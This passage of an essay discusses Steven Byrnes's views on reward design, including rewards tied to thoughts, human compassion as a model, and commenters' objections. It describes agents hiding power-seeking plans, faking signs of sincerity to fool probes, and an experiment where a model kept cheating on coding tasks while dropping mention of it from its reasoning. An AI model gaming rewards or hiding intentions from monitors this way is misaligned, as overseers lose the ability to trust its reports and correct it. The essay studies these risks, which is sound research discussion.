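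One critic in the comments accepts that this is a risk but not that it is certain. The critic argues that training rewards an agent for what happens within a limited period, so it reinforces a secret plan to gain power only if the plan leads to reward within that period. The critic adds that overseers only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes replies that people make plans that span far longer than anything they have experienced, such as his ten-year-old's thirty-year career plan. His example shows that long-range aims can develop from short-range rewards, but not that these aims usually turn out to be hostile.

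### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks people's social motives escape this problem because the brain also bases reward on what a person is thinking. For example, someone can feel pleased when they realize that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, although nothing new has happened outside their head.

*Reward Function Design* (2025) uses the example of a spider to explain the advantage of rewards that depend on thoughts as well as sensory signals. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people could stop the feeling by closing their eyes. Because the thought of a nearby spider also feels bad, they have a reason to deal with the spider.

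In Byrnes's account of compassion, part of the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when those people are present, with help from simple innate detectors. When the people are absent, it still responds to thoughts about them but stops learning, so we don't learn that a friend's suffering stops mattering once the friend is out of sight. Byrnes thinks the same process explains why he would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens for a trivial benefit to his wife, even if no one would ever know. The theory is speculative, and he says his understanding of these drives is incomplete.

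If Byrnes is right, human compassion is an example of a reward attached to a concept, which is what an engineer would like to build. The closest engineering equivalent is a reward based on a probe of the model's internal activity. But a commenter on the "behaviorist" essay points out that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it learns to fake good behavior. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks curiosity rewards, which also depend on an agent's thoughts, make alignment harder.

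An experiment at OpenAI supports the commenter's worry. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks it could cheat on and penalized it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This suggests why the brain might need to stop updating its detector when it has nothing to check the detector against. The result doesn't rule out Byrnes's approach, because written reasoning may be easier to disguise than internal activity.

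An agent could also treat its reward signal as fallible evidence about a hidden value, as a commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposes. Evidentialists think the brain does much the same. An agent designed this way would be cautious about irreversible actions, because later evidence might show that the signal had been wrong.

A reader of the "behaviorist" essay suggests subtracting five standard deviations of uncertainty from the expected reward as a rough way to calculate such caution. If ordinary coaching has an expected reward of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.02, it scores 0.8. If the paint shaker has an expected reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, it scores 0, so the agent goes on coaching. But this works only if the agent is unsure about the paint shaker, and an agent that had learned to equate fitness with the number on the tracker would not be.
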